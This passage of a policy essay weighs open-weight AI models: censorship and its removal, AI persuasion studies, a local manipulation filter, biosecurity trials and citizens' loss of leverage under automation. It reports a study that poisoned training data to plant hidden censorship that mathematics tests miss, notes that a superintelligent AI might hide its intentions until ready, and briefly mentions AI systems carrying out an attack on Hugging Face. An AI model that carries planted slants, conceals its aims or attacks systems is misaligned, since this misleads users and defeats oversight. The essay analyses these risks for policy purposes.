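Distillation seems to remove censorship largely as a side effect. DeepSeek's own smaller versions of R1 censored no more than 0.3 percent of the same questions. In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported a similar result with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the original model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT tested only one pair of models, using 152 pairs of questions. It also sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese models. These results are encouraging for home users, because the models small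 enough to run on their computers are often distilled.

But adding censorship to a model is just as easy as removing it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. A government could do the same to a popular model and upload the altered version under a reassuring name, and someone who tested it only on mathematics would not notice the change.

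Stanley raises a deeper difficulty. Retraining may bring back knowledge that a developer taught a model to withhold, but there may be nothing to bring back if the developer removed the subject from the original training data. The user would then have to supply the missing history from books or documents, and could do so only if they knew it was missing.

### A personal filter for incoming messages

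The most ambitious proposal is to use a local model as a personal filter that would read messages and posts before its owner did. It could block obvious fraud, check factual claims, point out omissions and warn its owner when a friendly stranger seemed to be steering the conversation. Because the model runs at home, users would not have to show their private messages to a company that might have its own reasons to influence them.

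There is good evidence that people could use help resisting AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Top competitive debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

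In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

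That finding suggests that a filter could simply condense each long message to a couple of sentences and deliver them slowly, rather than try to win the argument. A small model can summarise well enough for this. But the AI in the experiment wrote the shorter messages itself, and a summary that kept only the best arguments from a long message might be more persuasive than the full text.

Checking the claims is harder. Participants were very poor at noticing false ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims also persuaded about as well as accurate ones. A filter that caught false claims could therefore do some good, but small models contain less knowledge than large ones and would often have to look things up online, which would reveal to the search provider what the user was reading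 about. Fact-checking also doesn't help against a persuader who uses only true facts and leaves out everything on the other side.

Warning people that a message is AI-generated may not protect them from being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Hiding personal details from the persuader may not help much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises conflicting research. In one study, messages tailored to a person's psychology worked better, but in a larger set of experiments, personalisation made little difference.

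The four experiments show that the threat is real, but they don't show that a small local model could withstand a stronger persuader, because none of them gave participants an assistant of their own.

### Problems a filter would have

Openness gives a propagandist an advantage over people who use an open-weight model to filter out manipulation, because the propagandist can download the same filter and test drafts against it in private. Even if the filter misses only one manipulative draft in 1,000, a propagandist who can try thousands will probably find one that gets through, and can then send it to everyone who uses that filter. People could make this harder by retraining their filters in different ways. A secret filter would also be harder to practise against, but its users would have to trust the company that ran it.

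False alarms could also lead people to ignore a filter's warnings. If someone receives 200 messages a day and ten are manipulative, a filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will produce about 19 warnings, and about half of them will be mistakes. If the filter blocks messages instead of flagging them, its owner may never find out that it hid a genuine appeal from a neighbour.

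The filter also has its own slant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that supply it, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. The developer of a widely used filter would have similar power over what people believe about the messages they receive. Someone who used an unmodified Qwen model to check claims about Xinjiang might get the Chinese government's version. A censored model may still be a better fact-checker than its own answers suggest. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a Qwen model its own answers and attributed them to another model, it recognised the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

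People may not need perfect protection from manipulation. When the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had agreed to take part, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would struggle to get that much attention from strangers. Still, two points could decide a close election, and the effect of a conversation in the last week before the vote would have less time to fade.

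The simplest defence against a stranger's chatbot is to ignore it, and a very simple filter can block unknown senders. Such a filter would not protect against a hosted assistant that the user consults every day, because the user starts those conversations. If that assistant began to favour the government, switching to a local model would stop the provider from adjusting the answers from day to day. Any slant already in the local model's weights would remain until someone noticed it and retrained the model.

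## Whether wide possession helps defenders or attackers

A local model that helps its owner recognise a scam can also help a scammer write one, and developers who publish weights cannot restrict them to honest people. Advocates of wide possession reply that honest people far outnumber criminals, so a capability that everyone holds should prevent more harm than it causes. American gun owners make the same argument about firearms. Whether it holds for AI depends on how much the models help attackers compared with defenders, which differs between software and biology.

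### The armed bystander

In *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a September 2023 article for the website American Thinker, Dean argues that both sides lose a nuclear exchange, so safety depends on a few rational governments holding all the weapons. Guns are different, he says, because another armed person can stop a mass shooter. He presents wide gun ownership as a way to prevent both the tyranny that results when only the state has guns and the "society of plunder" that results when a ban leaves them to criminals.

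Dean thinks intelligence is like guns in that people need their own to defend against someone else's. A defendant who faces a skilled prosecutor needs a lawyer, and someone who faces another person's AI needs an AI. He wants governments to leave open models such as Meta's Llama 2 alone so that the public's AI stays nearly as capable as that of large corporations.

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander quotes a shorter version of the argument: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". This is right about weights that are already public, since law-abiding people would delete their copies and criminals would keep them. It is weaker for unreleased models, because a criminal can buy a smuggled gun but cannot train a frontier model. If developers stopped publishing weights, he would have to steal them or get them from a foreign state. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public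 case of such a theft up to December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

Dean and the slogan share an unstated premise that defending with a given capability costs about as much and takes about as long as attacking with it. A courtroom comes close to meeting this condition, because two lawyers work on the same case, hear each other's arguments and get time to reply. Mark Zuckerberg uses the courtroom example in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his August 2026 essay, where he argues that one superintelligent lawyer would make trials unfair but that giving everyone one would make them fairer.

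Guns are a weaker example of wide possession helping defenders than they seem, because a gun cannot stop a bullet. An armed bystander can only deter an attacker or shoot him once he has started. Deterrence works only if the attacker fears being caught or killed, and shooting him works only if the attack is slow enough to interrupt. A hacker in another country may have little to fear, and a new infection can spread for days before anyone notices it.

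In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares wide access to the most advanced AI with handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. He writes that strategists spent their careers working out a stable nuclear balance between two main players, and that even if a balance with billions of players exists, the world might go through a very destructive period before reaching it. But the number of players matters less than he suggests, and less than how much harm one person can do before others can respond. Billions of people own kitchen knives, for example, and we don't need a theory of deterrence to explain why society survives.

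### Software

Defenders of software have an advantage because they can look for flaws in their own code before they release it, and one repair can protect everyone who uses the program. Zuckerberg expects that if everybody had a superintelligent model for cybersecurity, all systems would be safer than they are today. There are early signs that AI can help defenders. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google tool that reportedly foiled an attempt in 2025 to exploit a previously unknown flaw, and they think AI could help rewrite old, vulnerable code to make it more secure.

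A patch protects only the machines that install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw, and a good model makes that comparison faster. If a million machines run the program and 90 percent install the patch within a week, the other 100,000 are still exposed, and attackers may now know about the flaw. AI can shorten the time it takes to find and patch a flaw, but it does little for a hospital that cannot switch off a scanner to update it.

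It therefore matters who gets a capability first. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could look for flaws while most attackers had no access to the model. Open models trail by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability, which gives defenders time to install patches before that ability spreads. Glasswing is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but it doesn't support Dean, because the defenders benefited from access that others lacked.

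A list of selected partners will leave out most of those who need protection, such as a charity with an old website. NVIDIA argues in its July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. In a blog post quoted by Axios, the company adds that defenders must be able to run these models on their own infrastructure when speed matters most. The break-in at Hugging Face, where closed models refused to help, supports this. Selective access and wide release can work together if the people who maintain widely used software get a capability first and everyone else gets it later.

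Zuckerberg wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the final version. He thinks wide access is safe because the police and the military have more weapons and intelligence than criminals, and will also have more compute and sometimes better models.

That is a sensible account of how to control criminals, but it undermines the other half of Dean's argument, because a state that can always outmatch a gang can probably outmatch an opposition party too. Zuckerberg wants AI to favour individuals over large institutions and help prevent government tyranny, yet he relies on the government's superior power to keep wide access safe.

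### Amodei on biology

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei describes misuse as his second-greatest fear, after authoritarian governments with superior models. This fear covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks, as well as serious alignment problems, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because applying safeguards to open weights or monitoring their use is very difficult, and withdrawing them is impossible.

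Amodei nevertheless rejects a ban on open weights. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and he points out that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. Such a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping an attacker. He favours limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing before release. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to it because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

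Amodei disputes the claim in NVIDIA's letter that wide access helps defenders, and considers the opposite at least as likely. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The United States authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturers then had to produce doses for much of the world. AI may help design a vaccine sooner, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

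He presents this as a possibility that tests should settle. Bengio and colleagues report only one study of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology, which suggests that attackers already do and that AI may increase their advantage. Bengio and colleagues also list ways AI could help defenders, such as detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up treatment development, but say there is little evidence so far on how well protective measures would work against AI-assisted threats.

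A developer may be able to publish a useful model without its most dangerous knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than adding safeguards afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI reported that its open gpt-oss models stayed below its thresholds for high-risk capabilities even after deliberate harmful retraining. Amodei mentions promising research by AE Studio and Anthropic on safer open models. If these methods prove reliable, people could keep using open models for programming, law and history without the models also giving instructions for making pathogens.

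### A trial with 153 novices

Models do well on written biology tests, but an attacker also needs practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of whether AI can supply that skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. One group used only the internet, and the other also used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

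Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn from a video than from text.

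The trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. It would be easier in others, because an attacker could study at home and take longer than eight weeks. The trial also did not test how much AI helps trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved since. Open models are only months behind the frontier, so people can probably now download a model that is more capable overall than the ones most participants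 used.

The trial found that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle in 2025, though it did not test defence. That gives governments something to control besides the model. Zuckerberg would limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier to regulate than knowledge. He would also speed up the approval of treatments. He admits there are few precedents for judging the danger, and says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear.

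### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander takes a similar view of open weights in general, and would not push for an early ban. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts eagerly once they happen, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the start of COVID-19. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

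He expects hacking and bioterrorism to give more warning. Criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage, and then governments will panic and restrict the models. He notes that the median non-state bioterrorism incident listed on Wikipedia killed no one. AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an attack that kills two people instead of one would prompt a ban before anyone could destroy a town.

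A median of zero deaths is less reassuring than it sounds, because the median would still be zero if 99 attacks killed nobody and one killed a million people.

Alexander concedes a stronger objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. If attempts occur at random, *r* times a year on average, the chance of no attempt in *t* years is:

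e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the interval lasts three years. With one attempt every two years on average, there is about a 22 percent chance that no attempt occurs in that time to give warning. If each doubling takes two months, the interval lasts 18 months and the chance rises to about 47 percent. Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures show only how much the argument depends on slow progress.

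Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should get governments' attention. Both claims are plausible, but a government alarmed by hacking might restrict only models' hacking abilities and leave their biological ones for later.

His argument also requires that a late ban still works. A government can stop new releases after the first small attack, but people would still have the models already released. That may be tolerable if that warning comes early. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds little. If ten releases each raised the risk by 10 percent, it would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

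### How dispersal could strengthen the state

After a disaster, a government that wanted to deal with the copies of a model already in circulation would have to find them. They could be on any computer powerful enough to run the model, so the government might monitor chip sales, electricity use and internet traffic, or require a licence to own the hardware. Those measures would also expose journalists who use a local model to work on leaked files.

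*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, makes this argument from the side of open source. It calls open models an important public good and one of the few checks on the power of AI companies, but sees no plan for defending against dangerous ones except something like global surveillance. The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He thinks that by the time an open model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, far stronger closed systems with unprecedented powers of surveillance would probably discover the terrorists. The essay objects that this would mean monitoring most or all users of open models worldwide, and the writer doubts that any country could do this quickly or alone.

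The writer goes too far in saying there is no other plan. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can control dangerous materials and stockpile medicines. These measures intrude much less on private life. But a frightened government may not choose the least intrusive response. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks.

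The deterrence argument for open weights depends on armed citizens making a government hesitate. After a disaster, many of those citizens might want the government to search their neighbours' computers. Orwell thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the police state, but fear of such a bomb could also lead the public to support one.

Closed models could provoke a backlash too. OpenAI's own systems carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a worse attack of that kind might lead to strict controls on AI. But the government would have one company to investigate, so it would have less reason to search private homes.

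Howard (2023), who supports openness, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, concentrate power, and perhaps undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment. In his view, adopting such controls now to avoid harsher ones later would cause the loss of liberty they are meant to prevent.

The case for early controls depends on what they cover. An early rule that kept a few very dangerous models from publication would restrict their developers, while a rule adopted after a disaster might have to restrict everyone with a powerful computer. Still, any government that wants more control can claim to be preventing something worse, so it should have to show that a particular model is dangerous. On present evidence, a restriction would be easier to justify for a model that gives novices real help with making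 pathogens than for one that is good at finding software flaws, because defenders need to find those flaws too.

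## What happens to citizens' leverage when AI does the work and the fighting

Rifles gave power even to people who never owned one, because an army that fought with rifles needed huge numbers of men to carry them. A government that needs its people has a reason to keep them reasonably content. Citizens' leverage is the power people hold over rulers because the state needs their work, taxes, obedience and military service. Defenders of wide gun ownership usually think of how a rifle protects its holder, and Orwell's rule is about what a weapon lets citizens do, but leverage depends on how much the state needs them. AI could make a person far more capable than her grandparents and still leave her with less leverage, if the state needs her less.

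### When armies needed everyone

According to a 2026 essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, the dominant soldier for centuries was a heavily trained horseman in armour, whom autocracies could supply more easily than democracies could. Gunpowder then gave the advantage back to the side with more men. Knights could no longer rely on putting down a peasant revolt, or hold back Napoleon's conscripts. The historian Harold James wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that soldiers and their families expected something in return for their sacrifices, and that both world wars led to wider voting rights.

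In the comments, several readers disputed the essay's history. One asked why there was so little democracy in 1500, when longbows, pikes and guns had already ended the knight's dominance. Another argued that easily replaced peasants never had much influence, and that liberty came from soldiers who were numerous but also skilled, prosperous and organised enough to make demands, like the heavy infantry of Athens. Mass armies also fought for Hitler and Stalin, so a state's need for soldiers gives them leverage only if they are able to use it.

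*When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay about the same danger, offers a rough formula that helps to explain the exceptions:

power = (violence or work) and coordination

A group has a say in politics if it can hurt the state, either by fighting or by stopping work, and if its members can act together. The writer admits that this formula leaves out priests, among others. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too poor, scattered and illiterate to withhold it together. Soviet citizens could read and had fairly modern communications, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise. AI could reduce people's power in both ways, since automation leaves them with less to withhold and surveillance makes it harder for them to act together.

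### What people can withhold

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. They draw on Charles Tilly, who thought this dependence led to more responsive institutions. A country that competes economically needs educated workers, so its government builds schools, and educated people are harder to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

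The table shows what a state needs from its people, how they can withhold it, and how automation might soften the blow.

| What the state needs | How people can withhold it | How automation could weaken the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Work | They strike | Machines keep most production going |
| Taxes | They refuse to pay, or stop earning | The state taxes companies that profit from AI |
| Obedience | They ignore rules in such numbers that officials cannot cope | Software detects and pursues far more violations |
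| Military and police service | They refuse to enlist, desert or disobey orders | Drones and robots replace people |

Obedience is the easiest of these to overlook. Even a democracy relies on most people following rules and paying taxes without an officer making them. If one driver in a hundred ignores a new parking charge, the city can fine them. If half of them do, the city has far too few officials to fine them all, and it may have to drop the charge. Cheap automated enforcement would let the city keep the charge in place for much longer, even if many drivers refused to pay.

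Kulveit and colleagues suspect that a state's everyday dependence on people may matter even more than voting, although voting is a more direct check on governments. They say this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

### What oil states suggest

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, already depend less on their people's work than other states do. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect advanced AI to give other governments similar incentives. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Oil weakens the economic reason, because a government can earn money from it without good schools.

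Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 75 percent of state revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 percent in Norway. In the average OECD country, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent in 2022. If AI companies and their corporate customers funded governments the way oil does in Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign that the curse had arrived. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its pipelines, jobs that AI could eventually do. It also has to plan for the day when the oil runs out, a limit that AI does not have.

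But oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both later had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil-rich autocracies share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. So Omanis had some leverage even though the state had little need for their taxes.

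Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Rulers who hand out benefits under pressure can take them back once the pressure eases. Better surveillance would help them discover plots early, and autonomous drones might defeat any uprising that still began.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and it has since built up a fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Good institutions can evidently restrain a government that has another source of income. But Norway's police, soldiers and civil servants were still people, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if AI did their jobs too.

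These warnings differ in scope. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the possibility that states will become able to produce weapons and use them on dissenters without popular support. Drago and Laine make a broader claim about rulers' incentives, and they think people can still change those incentives by choosing which technologies to build. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over companies and states even if nobody seeks power over anyone else, because companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors and states adopt it to keep up with rivals. Even the politicians nominally in charge might come to rely on systems they do not understand. On that account, electing better politicians would solve only part of the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for solving the rest.

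### A general strike before and after AI

People could lose leverage without losing their jobs. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 80 of which depend on human work. AI production then raises the government's other income until human work supplies only 10 of every 100 units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that depends on human work | 80 | 80 |
| Revenue from other sources | 20 | 720 |
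| Total revenue | 100 | 800 |
| Share that a general strike threatens | 80% | 10% |

Workers bring in as much as before. But if they all strike, the government still has 720 units, more than seven times its former budget, so it can wait for the strike to end.

The example assumes that AI keeps producing while people are on strike. That depends on who runs the power stations, delivers the spare parts and repairs the cooling systems. If half of the 90 units that AI produces in every 100 also depended on workers who joined the strike, the strike would threaten 55 units instead of 10. A few people in the right jobs can therefore have a lot of leverage, and everyone else benefits from it. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* cites France, where services make up about 80 percent of the economy but strikes in the remaining 20 percent can still paralyse the country.

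The writer suggests that office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers, whose strikes would shut down the economy. If so, people might keep most of their leverage until machines take over the last essential jobs, and then lose it quickly. The writer worries that this argument is hard to falsify, since a democracy about to lose its protection would look much like a safe one.

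New jobs might not give citizens leverage either. Suppose AI takes over manufacturing, transport and office work, and people become therapists, fitness instructors, personal chefs and craft brewers. They may like this work better and even earn more. But according to the essay, nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike. Some personal services matter more than podcasts. A childcare strike causes trouble today partly because it keeps parents from their jobs, but that would bother the state less if it no longer needed the parents' work.

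A basic income would protect people from poverty but not from this loss of leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could reduce that leverage further. A government that depends on its people's taxes needs their cooperation, but if people come to depend on the government's payments instead, it can threaten to stop paying them.

### Why a free model does not restore leverage

Suppose a translator at a government ministry downloads an open-weight model and finishes a week's work in a day. Her leverage still depends on what the ministry loses when she stops working, and the ministry can download the same model. If the model is good enough to do the job without her, her strike does the ministry little harm. Open weights even make her easier to replace, because the ministry doesn't have to pay a developer for access, and a developer who objects to strikebreaking can't cut the ministry off.

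A rifle was useless without somebody to carry it, so each extra rifle gave a state a reason to recruit another man. An AI model, by contrast, can help a worker or replace her, and her employer usually decides which.

A local model might still help people organise, for example by translating leaflets or going through an employer's accounts in private. In the formula, this would improve their coordination, but they would still need something to withhold.

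### Soldiers and police who refuse

A strike cuts a government's income, whereas a mutiny takes away its ability to enforce orders. A ruler with a full treasury can still fall if the police let the crowd into the palace, so even an oil state that hardly taxes its people has to keep its army loyal.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that relying on human soldiers and police restrains governments. Soldiers and police come from the population, so if a government badly mistreats their communities, they may stage a coup or stand by while someone else does. Individuals and whole units can also refuse a particular order, such as one to fire on a crowd. To do this, they need enough colleagues who feel the same way, but not a political programme.

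Suppose clearing a square of protesters takes 2,000 officers. If 500 of them refuse, the operation may fail, and the ruler cannot easily tell in advance which 500. If the same job takes 20 people supervising drones, the ruler can choose 20 loyalists and pay them very well. Automation would replace most of the people who might refuse, whether on their own or because friends and relatives persuaded them.

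Rulers have long looked for ways around this check. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions recruiting police from a different ethnic group so that they have less sympathy for the people they control. James notes that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine because he considers residents of Moscow and St Petersburg unsuited to it. Autonomous weapons would go further because they have no home region or family.

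Rulers might not be safer as a result. Drago and Laine point out that an automated army needs the consent of fewer people, which could make a coup easier for whoever controls it. But software can also restrict who may give orders, which could make a coup harder, and they leave open which effect would be larger. Either way, the outcome would depend on the few people with access to the controls.

Companies can refuse too, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. But unlike a soldier, who decides while looking at the crowd, a company decides in advance and from a distance. The Pentagon also soon had other suppliers.

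For now, armies still need soldiers. One reader of the essay on riflemen observes that in Ukraine, drones and infantry fight together on both sides, and infantry is as important as ever.

### Ruling people who will not cooperate

Another reader doubts that robots could ever free a ruler from the need for consent, and argues from military occupations, where the hard part comes after the battle. To get anything of value from a territory, a government has to hold it for years, and insurgents can deny it most of the area's resources. Even if the government knows who the insurgents are, killing them won't persuade everyone else to cooperate.

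A government facing mass protests at home is in a similar position. If it shoots the protesters, it may have to occupy its own country, and the reader guesses that governments lose such struggles 5 to 20 percent of the time. Even a 5 percent chance of losing everything is a good reason to offer concessions. On this view, governments will always need legitimacy, meaning that people accept their right to rule. Democracies are particularly good at winning it, so the reader expects them to last.

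One response is that future governments may not want much from their people, because they would only need robots to hold the mines and factories that supply more robots. The defender of legitimacy answers that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone there. Another participant suggests that the disagreement depends on whether a ruler would be willing to do that.

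Some rulers have been willing to kill their citizens on a large scale. Others held back partly because they needed a great many people to do the killing, and automated forces would remove that obstacle. Insurgents can disrupt farms, roads and pipelines that are spread across a country, but a state could heavily guard a few data centres and robot factories. Nearly every government's wealth now depends on the cooperation of millions of people, so governments still need legitimacy. They would need it less as that dependence declined.

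According to the essay, governments will probably find mass protests easier to ignore, while individual hackers and saboteurs may still be able to disrupt large systems. An open-weight model might help them. But this power would belong to the people most willing to cause damage, and most citizens may not support them.

### New groups the state might need

Automation could create new groups that a state has to satisfy, and one reader suggests drone operators. Small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, take skill and initiative to fly in battle. If these drones decide wars, a state will have to inspire loyalty in a large class of young, technically able people, much as Athens depended on its infantry. If the most advanced AI models decide wars instead, the state may only have to please between ten and a thousand technology leaders, who in turn need thousands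 of exceptional engineers. The reader thinks the rest of the population would then serve at best to make the government look legitimate.

The operators' leverage might not last, since an autonomous drone needs no pilot. That leverage might also do little for anyone else. According to the essay, only about 10 to 20 percent of the residents of Athens were citizens, and the others had no real political power.

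### Giving everyone a share of AI

People might also gain independence by owning AI and the hardware to run it. A household that could live on the income from its own machines would need neither an employer nor a government payment. Drago and Laine have a detailed plan for spreading AI to ordinary people in this way. They combine it with stronger democratic institutions and better defences against disasters, partly because they fear a disaster would lead governments to centralise AI.

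They would begin with tools that make people better at their jobs instead of replacing them. Small businesses would adapt models to their local knowledge and keep control of their data. Open weights would put pressure on AI companies' prices, and eventually there might be a graphics chip in every home. Later, when people can no longer compete with AI at most tasks, each person would have agents closely aligned with her judgement and tastes. The agents would earn money for her, and the state would tax her income rather than the agents' activities.

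Personal agents would address the revenue problem by keeping the state dependent on millions of taxpayers. But those taxpayers would have leverage over the state only if nobody else's agents could take over their work. Suppose a woman switches off her bookkeeping agent and her customers move to a large company's agent. The state taxes the company instead. She has leverage only if her agent depends on something the company cannot get, such as private data or her knowledge of local clients. Drago and Laine expect such knowledge to be valuable, but they do not claim that making people more productive is a permanent fix.

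Drago and Laine also acknowledge that powerful chips are expensive and that data centres can run models more cheaply than homes can. A system costing $20,000 a year might be a bargain for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most individuals. Even if prices fell, richer rivals could still buy something better. They say how much this matters depends on whether extra intelligence keeps bringing large gains, and they know of no general answer. They also expect AI tools to widen the gap between the most successful workers and the rest.

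There may be less time to carry out the plan than they assumed. In April 2025, they wrote that AI would take almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability if the length of tasks it could handle kept doubling every seven months. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, the same progress would take about four years.

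Owning property may not preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. If great landowners could not keep their power, a family with one graphics card may struggle to keep its own. Like a yeoman's land, the card would also offer little protection against the state.

### Employment so far

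AI seems to be affecting some workers, but it has replaced far less human work than these arguments assume. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of economy-wide job displacement.

They did find that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 105, for example, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 85. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

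Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations has stayed fairly stable or continued to grow. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would hire fewer beginners before making large layoffs. But a correct prediction about beginners doesn't mean that AI will go on to replace their managers.

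Researchers also disagree about how much of the gap AI has caused. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. According to SIEPR, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, so any decline that began much earlier must have had another cause. Brookings describes research on AI and the labour market as still at an early stage.

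The argument about lost leverage concerns a condition that no country has reached. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. A large fall in labour's share, or a steep rise in the share of state revenue that comes from AI companies, would be a better sign of lost leverage than unemployment, because people can keep their jobs even as the state needs them less.

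## Laws and proposals to protect or spread access

Most laws and proposals on access to AI address more immediate problems than citizens' loss of leverage: a government might forbid people to own models, companies might stop publishing them, few groups can train them, and some models may be too dangerous to publish. Laws on surveillance and outside scrutiny instead restrain the institutions that already have more power, regardless of what citizens own.

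### Possession: the right to compute

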